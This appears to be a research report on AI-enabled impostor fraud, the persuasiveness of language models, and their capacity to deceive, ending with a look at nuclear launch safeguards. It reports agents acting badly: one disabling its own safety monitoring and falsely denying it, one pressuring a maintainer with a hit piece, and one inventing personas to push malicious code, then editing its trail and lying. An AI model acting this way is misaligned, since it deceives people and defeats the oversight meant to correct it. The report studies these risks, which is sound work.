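The closest case to a sustained deception of officials by impostors became public in Mexico in October 2026. Police arrested a former state treasurer of Michoacán, three of his relatives and a bodyguard. Prosecutors accuse them of running an extortion network that impersonated Supreme Court justices, state governors, mayors and members of the president's staff. Aristegui Noticias' *Cómo un exfuncionario estatal de Michoacán montó con IA una sofisticada red* (2026) reports that the network had been taking large sums since at least 2021, sometimes with threats. A court has ordered the five to stand trial, but the allegations are still unproven.

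The network worked in two stages, according to Diario Amanecer's *Caen cinco por presunta red de extorsión que usaba IA para suplantar* (2026). First, someone posing as a senior official's private secretary called to win the target's trust and collect personal details. Then the "official" made contact and asked for money for political operations, a faster payment, a job for somebody or a contract. The targets included politicians, officials and business people. The network could also generate conversations between two fake officials and send the recordings to the victim as evidence. Investigators linked at least 19 phones to the calls and matched some of them to numbers that had contacted victims.

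AFP's *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices* (2026) describes the judges and governors as the people extorted, while the Mexican reports describe them mainly as the people imitated. None of the reports lists who paid. The network is also unlikely to have used AI throughout. Voice cloning was much cruder in 2021, and the former treasurer had the phone numbers and inside knowledge of how state governments operate, which would have helped a good human mimic just as much.

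Other impostors address the public. Callers who posed as President Biden tried to influence voters before a primary election in 2024. *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice* (Cole, 2026) describes a Florida resident who got a voicemail in the local sheriff's cloned voice. In India, fake videos of the prime minister and chief ministers advertise welfare schemes that don't exist, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Deepfake Ads of PM, CMS Used To Dupe Public* (2026). These cases show how easy it has become to imitate officials, but the victims had little power that an impostor could misuse.

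### What the impostors had in common

| Person imitated | Channel | What the impostor sought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arup's finance chief, 2024 | Message, then video call | Money | $25 million sent |
| Dmytro Kuleba, 2024 | Email, then video call | Political answers | Senator became suspicious and ended the call |
| Marco Rubio, 2025 | Texts and voicemails, Signal | Probably information or access | Failed, according to a US official |
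| Intesa's chief executive and a lawyer, 2026 | WhatsApp, then phone | Money | €95 million sent, about €53 million recovered |
| Singapore's prime minister and others, 2026 | WhatsApp, then Zoom | Money | US$3.8 million lost |
| Mexican justices, governors and others, 2021–2026 | Phone calls and messages | Money, jobs, contracts | Large sums, according to prosecutors |

All of these impostors used ordinary phones, email or commercial apps. None of them sent a false diplomatic cable or a false order over a military network. Anyone with an official's phone number or email address can use these informal channels, and the messages don't seem unusual because real officials use them too. CyberScoop notes that members of the Trump administration regularly discussed government business on Signal. This made a fake Rubio on Signal more plausible in 2025 than it would have been if American officials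 had used only government systems.

In several of the successful frauds, the impostors also supplied their own confirmation, using a lawyer to vouch for the chief executive, a table of dignitaries to vouch for the prime minister, and recorded conversations to back up the Mexican officials. Before AI, a swindler needed accomplices who could act, but now one person can produce several witnesses. The number of people who seem to agree is therefore much weaker evidence than it used to be. Checks that the impostor doesn't control, such as calling back on a known number, still work.

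Where the reports explain how a deception ended, nobody seems to have caught it by hearing a flaw in the voice. Cardin grew suspicious of what the caller was asking, Fideuram noticed where its money was going, and Arup's employee asked head office. This is encouraging for defence, because better voice cloning won't make a strange request seem normal. But both companies noticed only after the money had left, and Fideuram recovered little more than half of it despite reacting quickly. For actions that can't be even partly reversed, a check an hour later is useless.

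It is hard to say how much the AI contributed. Impostors have fooled powerful people without it, as in the 2008 hoax call to Pakistan's president. Whoever impersonated Wiles had her contacts, and the Mexican network had a former treasurer. In these cases, knowing whom to call and what to ask for may have mattered as much as a convincing voice. A language model could supply some of that knowledge from public sources, but not what an official has said only in private.

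### The cases nobody hears about

Cases become public when a victim complains, an investigator makes an arrest or a target sees through the fake. Successful deceptions are the least likely to become public. Fideuram sent its €95 million in February 2026, but newspapers didn't report it until September. The FBI initially said the campaign against US officials began in April 2025, then seven months later found signs of it from 2023. The Mexican network allegedly operated for about five years.

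The cases missing from the record probably differ from the known ones. Somebody eventually notices when money is stolen, but an official who shares a secret with an impostor posing as a colleague may never find out, because nothing disappears. Thefts of money may be prominent in the record as much because victims notice them as because impostors want money. Intelligence services, which have the most use for secrets, also have no reason to announce their successes.

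Many failed attempts presumably go unreported too, because officials delete clumsy messages without telling anyone. We therefore can't calculate a success rate from the known cases, and a guess could be too high or too low.

A deception that led to a military strike would be harder to hide than a stolen secret, because the strike would be public even if its cause stayed hidden for years. No such case has surfaced, which is some evidence that nobody has yet used AI to cause a strike this way. It is weaker evidence that nobody could, since most known impostors wanted money and had no reason to try.

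## How persuasive are language models?

Unlike an impostor, who relies on someone else's authority, an AI that speaks for itself can persuade people only with its arguments. Since 2025, researchers have tested how persuasive those arguments are in experiments with well over 100,000 participants. On policy questions, a conversation of about ten minutes with an AI typically moved opinions by 9 to 13 points on a 100-point scale. Champion debaters moved opinions less. Most of the AI's effect wore off within a year.

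### What a percentage-point effect means

In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. A computer then assigns each of them at random to a treatment or control group. The treatment group chats with a model that argues for the statement, while the control group chats about something neutral. Everyone then rates the statement again.

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference in their final ratings must come from the conversation or from chance. The control group is needed because ratings change even without the conversation. If the average rating rises from 48 to 62 in the treatment group and from 48 to 50 in the control group, the effect is 12 percentage points, not 14.

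A 12-point effect does not mean that 12% of people changed sides. Take 100 people, with 50 as the line between opposing a policy and supporting it:

| What happens | Average shift | People who change sides |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves from 30 to 42 | 12 points | 0 |
| Everyone moves from 45 to 57 | 12 points | 100 |
| 12 people jump from 0 to 100 and 88 stay where they are | 12 points | 12 |

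The average is the same in every row. The last row is the most worrying for catastrophic risk, because one person whose views change completely may be more dangerous than a hundred whose views soften a little.

### How far opinions move

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest set of experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 adults in the UK talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The average effect was 9.4 points. A chat was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. They estimated that the best combination of model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.5.

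Results for political candidates varied by country. For *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and had a model argue for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, about four times the effect of video advertisements from earlier elections. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues found shifts of about 10 points among voters who had opposed the candidate, roughly as large as the average effect on policies.

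Nature Asia points out that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. That may have made them more resistant, although they had also agreed to listen. The effects may have been smaller in the US because most Americans had already firmly made up their minds about Trump and Harris.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. They counted how many people supported a policy afterwards, so their figures show people changing sides and are not comparable with the average shifts above. Talking with an AI raised support for making illegal immigrants eligible for cheaper in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The video lasted at most a minute and the chat about seven turns, so some of the AI's lead may be due to people spending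 more time with the argument. In a second experiment with newer models, the effects ranged from 11.8 points for xAI's Grok 4 to 18.7 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, looked beyond politics. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, had 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India form a view on a public policy, an investment or a nutritional supplement. About a third read one-sided information cards. The rest talked with the model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. In half of these conversations it also had instructions to use manipulative tactics. Of the people who began on the other side, these shares switched:

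| Subject | Information cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The AI had its largest advantage on investments, perhaps because conversation helped people with unfamiliar technical details. On health, the AI without manipulative instructions did no better than the cards, which were unusually effective there, and people found the model repetitive. Responses in India also differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A result from British volunteers may therefore be weak evidence of how people in other countries would respond, and even weaker evidence of how their generals would.

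### Against champions and professionals

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested six models against stronger competition than a one-minute advertisement: people with more skill and more reason to try. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The models also faced 19 professional canvassers, who had typically tried to persuade people in about 10,000 conversations over their careers, and 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The people they tried to persuade did not know whether they were talking with a human or an AI.

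| Persuader | Average shift compared with control |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 12.9 points |

In the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved slightly, but the improvement could have been due to chance. No individual persuader in the debating and tournament groups had an estimated effect above the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human.

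The format of these contests favored the AI. Everyone typed, and nobody could paste in prepared text. The AI could produce 294 words in under a second, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Persuaders and listeners were also strangers, so the AI did not have to compete with a trusted friend or colleague.

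There is much less evidence about speech. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) found that a model could persuade people in spoken dialogue too, but the study's audio group had only 24 people.

### What makes the models persuasive

The best-supported explanation is that models persuade by giving people many factual claims, some of them false. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested eight sets of instructions, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from simply telling it to be persuasive. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

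Post-training, the further training developers give a model after it has learned to predict text, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. The most successful method used a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's opinions. At every turn, it selected the most promising of at least 12 possible replies. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, publicly downloadable model from about 6 points to about 9, level with a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Training models only to imitate successful conversations made no clear difference.

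Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. Across all the experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, because telling another model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found almost no relation between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether listeners felt that the persuader had made things up.

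The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The slowed-down AI still made about 12 claims in each conversation, more than twice as many as the coached debaters, but was no more persuasive. Chen and colleagues found that the instruction to use information made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more persuasive but nearly halved the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5, from 20.4 points to 11.0. In their conversations, people tended to shift more when the model urged them to do something concrete, such as calling a representative, but not when it cited sources or numbers. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so a model may urge action mainly on people who already seem convinced.

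Akbulut and colleagues found that instructing Gemini to manipulate people made no significant difference to what people believed or did in nine of twelve comparisons across the three subjects. The instructions did change how Gemini argued. In its replies about public policy, it used tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt 30.3% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief.

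### Does it help to know the listener?

Tailoring arguments to each individual, a common worry about AI, has so far made them little more persuasive. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant advantage for tailored messages over generic ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear gain either. In the much larger 2025 experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave models people's initial opinions and their reasons for them, and in some conditions also trained models on details such as age and party. Personalizing the arguments in these ways increased their persuasive effect by an average of 0.43 points.

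A study of 900 people by Salvi and colleagues seems to point the other way. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports the study's finding that GPT-4 with personal information about its listener had 81.2% higher odds of persuading than a human without that information. But this comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it can't show how much the information contributed.

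The AI in these experiments had only a few facts about each person from a questionnaire, far less than an AI companion might learn over months of private conversation. The results make it unlikely that an AI could win over a general by learning his age and politics, but they don't show what it could do after a year as his confidant.

### What a thousand times more computing would add

Larger models tend to be more persuasive. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same post-training, each tenfold increase in initial training compute added about 1.83 points to their persuasive effect. If that trend held, a thousandfold increase would add about 5.5 points (with an uncertainty range of 4.3 to 6.8). A model with an effect of 12 points would then reach about 17 or 18, though this is an extrapolation rather than a forecast.

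Persuasiveness could rise faster or slower than the line predicts. The line came from models with identical post-training, and among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, size made no reliable difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than Grok 3, which had used an estimated 12 times as much computing. It also beat an older version of itself by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing. If persuasiveness rises sharply again, better post-training is more likely to be the cause than more computing.

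This is some evidence that an AI would not become irresistibly persuasive just by getting larger, but it is weaker evidence that a deliberate effort to build a persuasive AI would fail. In the scenario Barnes described, developers could train a model on 30 million conversations, over 500 times as many as the reply-choosing model learned from. Nobody has published the results of an attempt on that scale.

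### Saying and doing

A change of opinion does harm only when someone acts on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 adults in the UK to sign real petitions, on subjects including nuclear disarmament. To sign, people had to go to another website and give their name and email address. Talking with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

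The models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to sign. In each experiment, the two effects were not significantly correlated across conditions. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but of eight strategies it raised signatures least. A mixture of all the strategies raised them most, by 23.7 points.

The AI changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, but the people it moved to act were mainly existing supporters. An AI trying to start a war by deceiving a decision-maker might therefore get further by nudging an official who already favours a strike than by converting one who opposes it.

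Talking with an AI also changed what people did with their money. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence. Professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence, although their company had spent years raising money for that charity. In the DeepMind experiments, 60% to 62% of people who had talked with the AI staked a small bonus on their chosen investment, compared with 52% of those who had read the cards. The AI had no significant effect on what people did about health.

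All of these acts took little time or money: a minute for a signature and at most a pound for a donation. An official who starts a war or breaks a safety rule risks a career, a prison sentence and other people's lives. Even changing opinions and getting signatures took different strategies, so we can't soundly extrapolate from a signature to a launch order.

### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026 Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues followed up with the people in their experiments. Five to ten months after the original conversations, 2,782 of those who had discussed policies rated the policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When people who had discussed Save the Children received another £1 after about four and a half months, the earlier conversation had no detectable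 effect on how much they gave.

More of the persuasive effect survives over shorter periods. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained after more than a month in their experiments on voters.

Persuasion fades over time, but this offers little protection against a single irreversible act, such as a gatekeeper's decision to release the AI in an AI-box game. Changing what a whole society believes would require repeated conversations, and nobody yet knows whether their effects accumulate or people grow tired of them.

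### From paid volunteers to guarded officials

The participants were paid to read what their partner wrote. In the contest with the debaters, they earned about £12 an hour and talked for a median of 14 minutes. But an official can delete a message without reading it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suspect that getting people to engage may be a bigger obstacle than choosing the right technique. That obstacle doesn't apply to an AI that already advises the official.

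Expertise may give some protection. In the contest with human persuaders, the AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The difference is modest, and knowing about rail policy is quite different from knowing how to evaluate a report of a missile attack. Knowing that a message comes from an AI may not help much either. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

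The volunteers also heard only one side during the conversation, whereas a head of government has advisers who can object. If an AI moved an official 13 points one way and an adviser as persuasive as the elite debaters moved the official 8 points the other way, simple subtraction would leave a 5-point shift. Nobody has tested whether the effects combine like this, and a trusted adviser might be far more persuasive than a debater who is a stranger. The adviser would be no help if the AI had persuaded the official to keep the matter secret, or if the adviser had relied on the same AI.

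Average persuasive effects may understate the danger from unusual people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that willingness to take some drastic step follows a bell curve with an average of 30 and a standard deviation of 20, and that people act only if they score above 90. About one person in 740 would act. If an AI raised everyone's score by 12 points, about one in 120 would act, six times as many, though the typical person would still be far from acting. An AI that can talk to thousands of people needs to persuade only a few unusual ones, provided that one of them controls something destructive and nobody reports the conversations first.

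The calculation assumes that persuasion affects people close to drastic action as much as everyone else, which may not be true. Current experiments are also poorly suited to finding such people. If one person in 10,000 would respond in an extreme way, a sample of 5,000 has about a 60% chance of including none of them. Researchers can't ethically test this by trying to persuade people to cause real harm, so the evidence on drastic acts will remain indirect.

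## How well do language models deceive people?

An AI can change people's minds honestly, and it deceives them only if it leaves them believing something false. Most persuasion experiments can't distinguish honest persuasion from deception because they measure opinions, such as views on tuition fees, that can't be marked right or wrong. Researchers who study deception therefore use questions with known answers, or games in which a player has something to hide.

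In most of these experiments, researchers tell the model to mislead people, so the results measure its ability to deceive but don't show whether it would do so untold. In short tests, models given such instructions have misled people more often than human persuaders did. In 2026, a few AI agents also lied to people or pressured them without being instructed to.

### Wrong answers on purpose

The clearest comparison of human and AI persuaders comes from the quiz experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Of its 1,242 paid participants, 888 answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and the rest chatted about each question with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. The persuader argued for the right answer on about half the questions and the wrong one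 on the others, and human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

| Partner | Correct answers when the partner argued for the right option | Correct answers when the partner argued for the wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

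Claude persuaded people more effectively than the human persuaders did, whether or not it was misleading them, and its lead was larger when it was. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, beliefs in the study moved 17 percentage points after people talked with the AI and 9 after they talked with a human.

Claude's lies lowered people's accuracy by 15.1 percentage points, while its honest advice raised it by 12.2. People were already right 70% of the time on their own, so they had less room to improve than to get worse. On balance, the honest advice removed about two-fifths of the mistakes people would have made alone, while the lies reduced the number of correct answers by about a fifth.

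Other experiments don't show the same advantage for the truth. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), about 1,200 people judged whether statements were true and then read an explanation by GPT-3, a much older model. Its dishonest explanations were more convincing than its honest ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that true claims had an advantage only when people were already very confident of their own answer, so a lie is most likely to work on a subject the listener knows little about.

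Claude may have succeeded partly because it sounded certain. It wrote about 70 words per question, while the humans wrote 14, and it used more words such as "completely" and "totally", which were associated with higher compliance. This explanation is tentative because the analysis only counted words and didn't examine how Claude used them.

Claude also lost credibility as the quiz went on. Its lead over the human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each question after that, mostly because people followed its wrong advice less often. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% sure of a right answer that Claude argued against, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%, but there was no such drop for human persuaders.

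### Advice that people can't check

Jones and colleagues studied how people learn to distrust an AI. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI adviser for up to five minutes each. When they learned the correct answer after every conversation, an adviser that had always been right went on to convince them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong still convinced them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that had always been right.

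A record of honest advice can also make a later lie more convincing. In the first experiment, the AI gave 24 students four correct pieces of advice each, then argued for a false answer. Their confidence moved towards that answer by an average of 46 points. The group was small, and the last question was the one each student had been least sure about. Still, a patient deceiver would do much the same, giving good advice for a long time and then lying once, on a question where the target has no firm view.

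Benton and colleagues tested AI advice in a setting more like office work. Participants had 30 minutes to make a business decision based on 40,000 words of documents, with help from an AI assistant. The assistant was either honest or instructed to sabotage them subtly, moderately or aggressively. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) reports that 56% of those with the aggressive saboteur decided wrongly, compared with 19% of those with the honest assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports a 40 percentage point increase in errors and 108 participants. If participants were split evenly among the four versions, only about 27 used each one, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

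This experiment is closer to a dangerous case than the quizzes are. The participants would have needed more than half an hour to find the truth in the documents, so they relied on the assistant to read for them. An official with a long intelligence file and a short deadline is in a similar position, although colleagues may have read the file.

### Games of hidden identity

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has run the largest experiments on deception. About 16,000 people played games in which they had a secret and an incentive not to share it if their partner was an AI. In a December 2025 talk, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen described the AI systems as "superhuman" at extracting the secrets. She gave no success rates, so it is unclear how far the systems surpassed people. Getting a secret out of someone is also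 easier in one respect than getting them to act, because they may not realise that they have done anything important.

Passing for human is a simpler deception, and models have done it for some time. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, people judged a system based on GPT-4 to be human about half the time, and judged real humans to be human about two-thirds of the time. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a model passed for human in Finnish in games lasting 30 to 100 minutes, though only 36 people completed the experiment.

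Models leave traces when they lie, but people tend to look for the wrong ones. *RogueAI* (2026) asked members of the Italian public to question AI agents and find the deceptive one. Players succeeded in 56.6% of the 415 sessions, while a simple statistical program that used only surface features of the answers succeeded 75.6% of the time. In *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026), an AI system tried to identify the liars from transcripts of Mafia, a party game in which a few players lie about their role. It found them less often when GPT-4o had played than when people had.

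The same generation of models may be bad at keeping secrets. In the game Chameleon, one player has to guess a secret word from hints given by the others, who try not to reveal too much. *Study Shows Strategic Weakness in AI During Deception Games* (2025), from the Center for Autonomy at UT Austin, reports that AI players guessed the word about 87% of the time, largely because the other AI players gave it away. A deceiver that reads people well but reveals too much would do well in a short call, but badly in a long correspondence.

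### Targeted phishing

Targeted phishing, or spear phishing, uses details about the recipient to make a fraudulent message believable. It is the only kind of deception that researchers regularly test on people at work who aren't expecting an experiment. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 9,000 people at a large university received emails that seemed to come from inside the organisation. Emails written by a language model were as effective as those written by communications professionals, and they are much cheaper to produce.

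In controlled simulations, people fall for phishing of all kinds roughly 9% to 20% of the time, according to *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026). Rates like these are more useful to a thief, who can write to hundreds of people and use anybody's password, than to someone who has to fool one of the few people able to cause a catastrophe.

Trials on the most sensitive targets are rare for ethical reasons. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) generated emails from people's public social media posts, but the researchers chose not to send them to those people and instead asked volunteers to rate the emails alongside real phishing messages. Ratings measure whether an email looks plausible, not whether a busy person would act on it. Phishing also requires little from the target, usually a click or a password, and the target has to believe the story for only a minute.

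### Deception without instructions

Instructed and unprompted deception can be hard to tell apart. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers told a model to defend its goal at all costs, and the model gave evasive answers when questioned about its conduct. The researchers had given it a motive to deceive but had not ordered it to. Three cases from 2026 involve agents with more ordinary instructions.

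In February an AI agent that called itself MJ Rathbun offered a small improvement to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code. The agent responded with a blog post that attacked him personally and accused him of prejudice. Shambaugh's account on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes this as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The Decoder reports that the agent's owner later came forward anonymously, apologised, and said he had neither ordered the post nor read it before publication.

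Nobody can confirm that account, so a human may have had more to do with the post than he admits. The case is also better evidence of pressure than of deception. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the contribution was clearly AI-generated, and Shambaugh didn't give in to the pressure.

OpenAI disclosed a plainer falsehood in October. While moving a program to a new setting, an agent removed its safety monitoring and then "falsely claimed" to the user that it had not, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company could not yet tell whether the cause was overzealous obedience or a tendency to evade monitoring. The agent may have lied to avoid correction, or it may have described its work wrongly without any such aim,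 but the user would have been misinformed either way.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes the most elaborate case, which came to light on 28 July. AISI was testing how well seven models could solve a hacking challenge, with internet access on and some safety filters off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Nine of those runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in all.

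In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then invented several people and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. According to Semafor, the agent also claimed to have made an innocent mistake, although under Anthropic's written principles its models should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive". The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

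Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but it was working on a hacking task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led it to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The plan also depended on malicious code, so it doesn't strictly count as "information alone", but the deception would have been much the same if the agent had wanted a false document approved.

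### What a longer deception would need

Some catastrophic deceptions might take only one phone call, but most would need a story that stays consistent for weeks, several seemingly independent sources that agree, and an answer when the target checks. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) point out in *Among Us* that earlier studies usually looked at a single false statement or a choice between two options, rather than open-ended deception in pursuit of a longer-term goal. They study open-ended deception instead, but in a game.

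The longer a deception lasts, the harder it is to keep consistent. Suppose an AI sends ten messages a day for four weeks, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a contradiction that exposes it. Its chance of getting through all 280 messages is about 6%. If the chance of such a contradiction is 1 in 1,000 per message, its chance of getting through rises to about 76%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a modest improvement in reliability could matter more to a deceiver than better arguments. An AI could make its story more consistent by looking up its earlier lies before each reply, as the imitation system in *Who are you?* (2026) does with relevant messages from the real person's past.

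Nobody seems to have tested whether an AI can keep someone believing one lie for weeks. In the closest study, by Kirk and colleagues, which Gausen also describes, 3,500 people talked with AI systems over a month. People sought more of the AI's company even as they enjoyed it less. This suggests that an AI could hold someone's attention for long enough to sustain a lie, but the study didn't test whether the person would keep believing it.

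Mythos 5 tried to create several agreeing sources, but it failed with one maintainer. Human fraudsters have succeeded with the same idea. An AI can easily write in five different voices, but it is harder to give five invented people pasts that withstand checking. The target can look up each of them, and exposing one casts doubt on the rest.

Researchers have tested cross-checking only in simple forms. Participants in the quiz were not allowed to search the web, so the results show how well Claude misled people who had no other source. Jones and colleagues found that immediate feedback sharply reduced the influence of a bad adviser. Warnings also helped. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), an AI shifted people's beliefs less when they were shown which manipulative tactics it was using. But the feedback and warnings in these studies were correct and came from the researchers. In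 a real deception, feedback might arrive after the damage is done or come from a source that the deceiver controls.

### Clumsy liars or weak tests?

A sceptic can point out that the known agents deceived people badly. MJ Rathbun made its target angry and became notorious. One volunteer refused to do what Mythos 5 asked, and another member of the public suspected its code and opened it in a secure, isolated environment. The false denial at OpenAI was about a change that the company could discover for itself. Even in the laboratory, quiz takers grew warier of a deceptive AI within ten questions, and someone guarding a weapon has far more reason to be suspicious than they did.

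However, the laboratory results are out of date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o are much weaker than the models of late 2026, and in the experiments they had only a few minutes and little or no chance to research their targets. Mythos 5 had days and did the research without being asked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that people who know AI well or use it often are just as likely to be deceived as others. It also warns that training a model to be truthful can instead reward lies that are harder to detect.

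In all of the sceptic's examples, the target had time to check and was free to refuse. Where people had neither the time nor the means to check, as in the business decision, a misleading AI did great damage. Better models might be dangerous without being much more convincing if they learn to choose such moments. AISI itself judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, not on any technical barrier.

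The failures may also be unrepresentative, as with the impostors. AISI could count its cases because it had a record of everything its agents did and searched all 122 runs. The maintainer saw only some unfamiliar accounts asking him to approve a change. If he had approved it, he would have had no reason to suspect anything unusual.

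## Could a fake message start a nuclear war?

A forger could try to start a nuclear war by sending soldiers a fake launch order, or by faking evidence of an attack, such as a video, to persuade a leader to order a launch. Armed forces have spent decades building codes and procedures against fake orders. Those codes don't protect against fake evidence, because a leader who believes it can still give an order with the right code.

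### Forged orders

The United States has disclosed more about its launch procedure than other nuclear powers have. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, described roughly these steps:

1. The president talks with senior officers and advisers on a secure conference call and chooses from a prepared list of attack options.
2. An officer in the Pentagon's command centre reads out a short challenge code. The president answers with the matching code from a card that he or an aide carries.
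3. The command centre sends the launch crews a coded message of about 150 characters, which contains the war plan, the launch time and codes that unlock the weapons.
4. Officers in each crew take sealed codes from a safe and compare them with the codes in the message.
5. If the codes match, two officers turn their launch keys. For land-based missiles, a second crew in another launch centre normally has to do the same.

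These steps establish that the order came from the president but don't test whether it is wise. According to *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, an essay in Foreign Affairs (Dumbacher, 2025), American law doesn't require the president to consult anyone before ordering a launch, and nobody can recall a missile in flight.

A cloned voice would get a forger no further than the second step. The officer who reads the challenge doesn't have to judge the voice, because a caller without the card can't answer, however much he sounds like the president. The real codes are secret, but if the response were two random letters, a guess would have a 1 in 676 (26²) chance of being right, and the first wrong answer would alert everyone on the call. A forger who wrote directly to the crews would have to match longer codes. Ten random letters and digits allow 36¹⁰ combinations, or about 3.7 quadrillion.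 The message would also have to arrive over a military network, and none of the known impostors has managed that.

The forger could instead try to trick an insider into revealing the codes, as phishers do with passwords. Insiders can be careless. General Hugh Shelton, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his memoirs that the president's card went missing for months while Bill Clinton was in office. But the card would help only someone who could also get onto the secure call, where the other participants would expect the real president.

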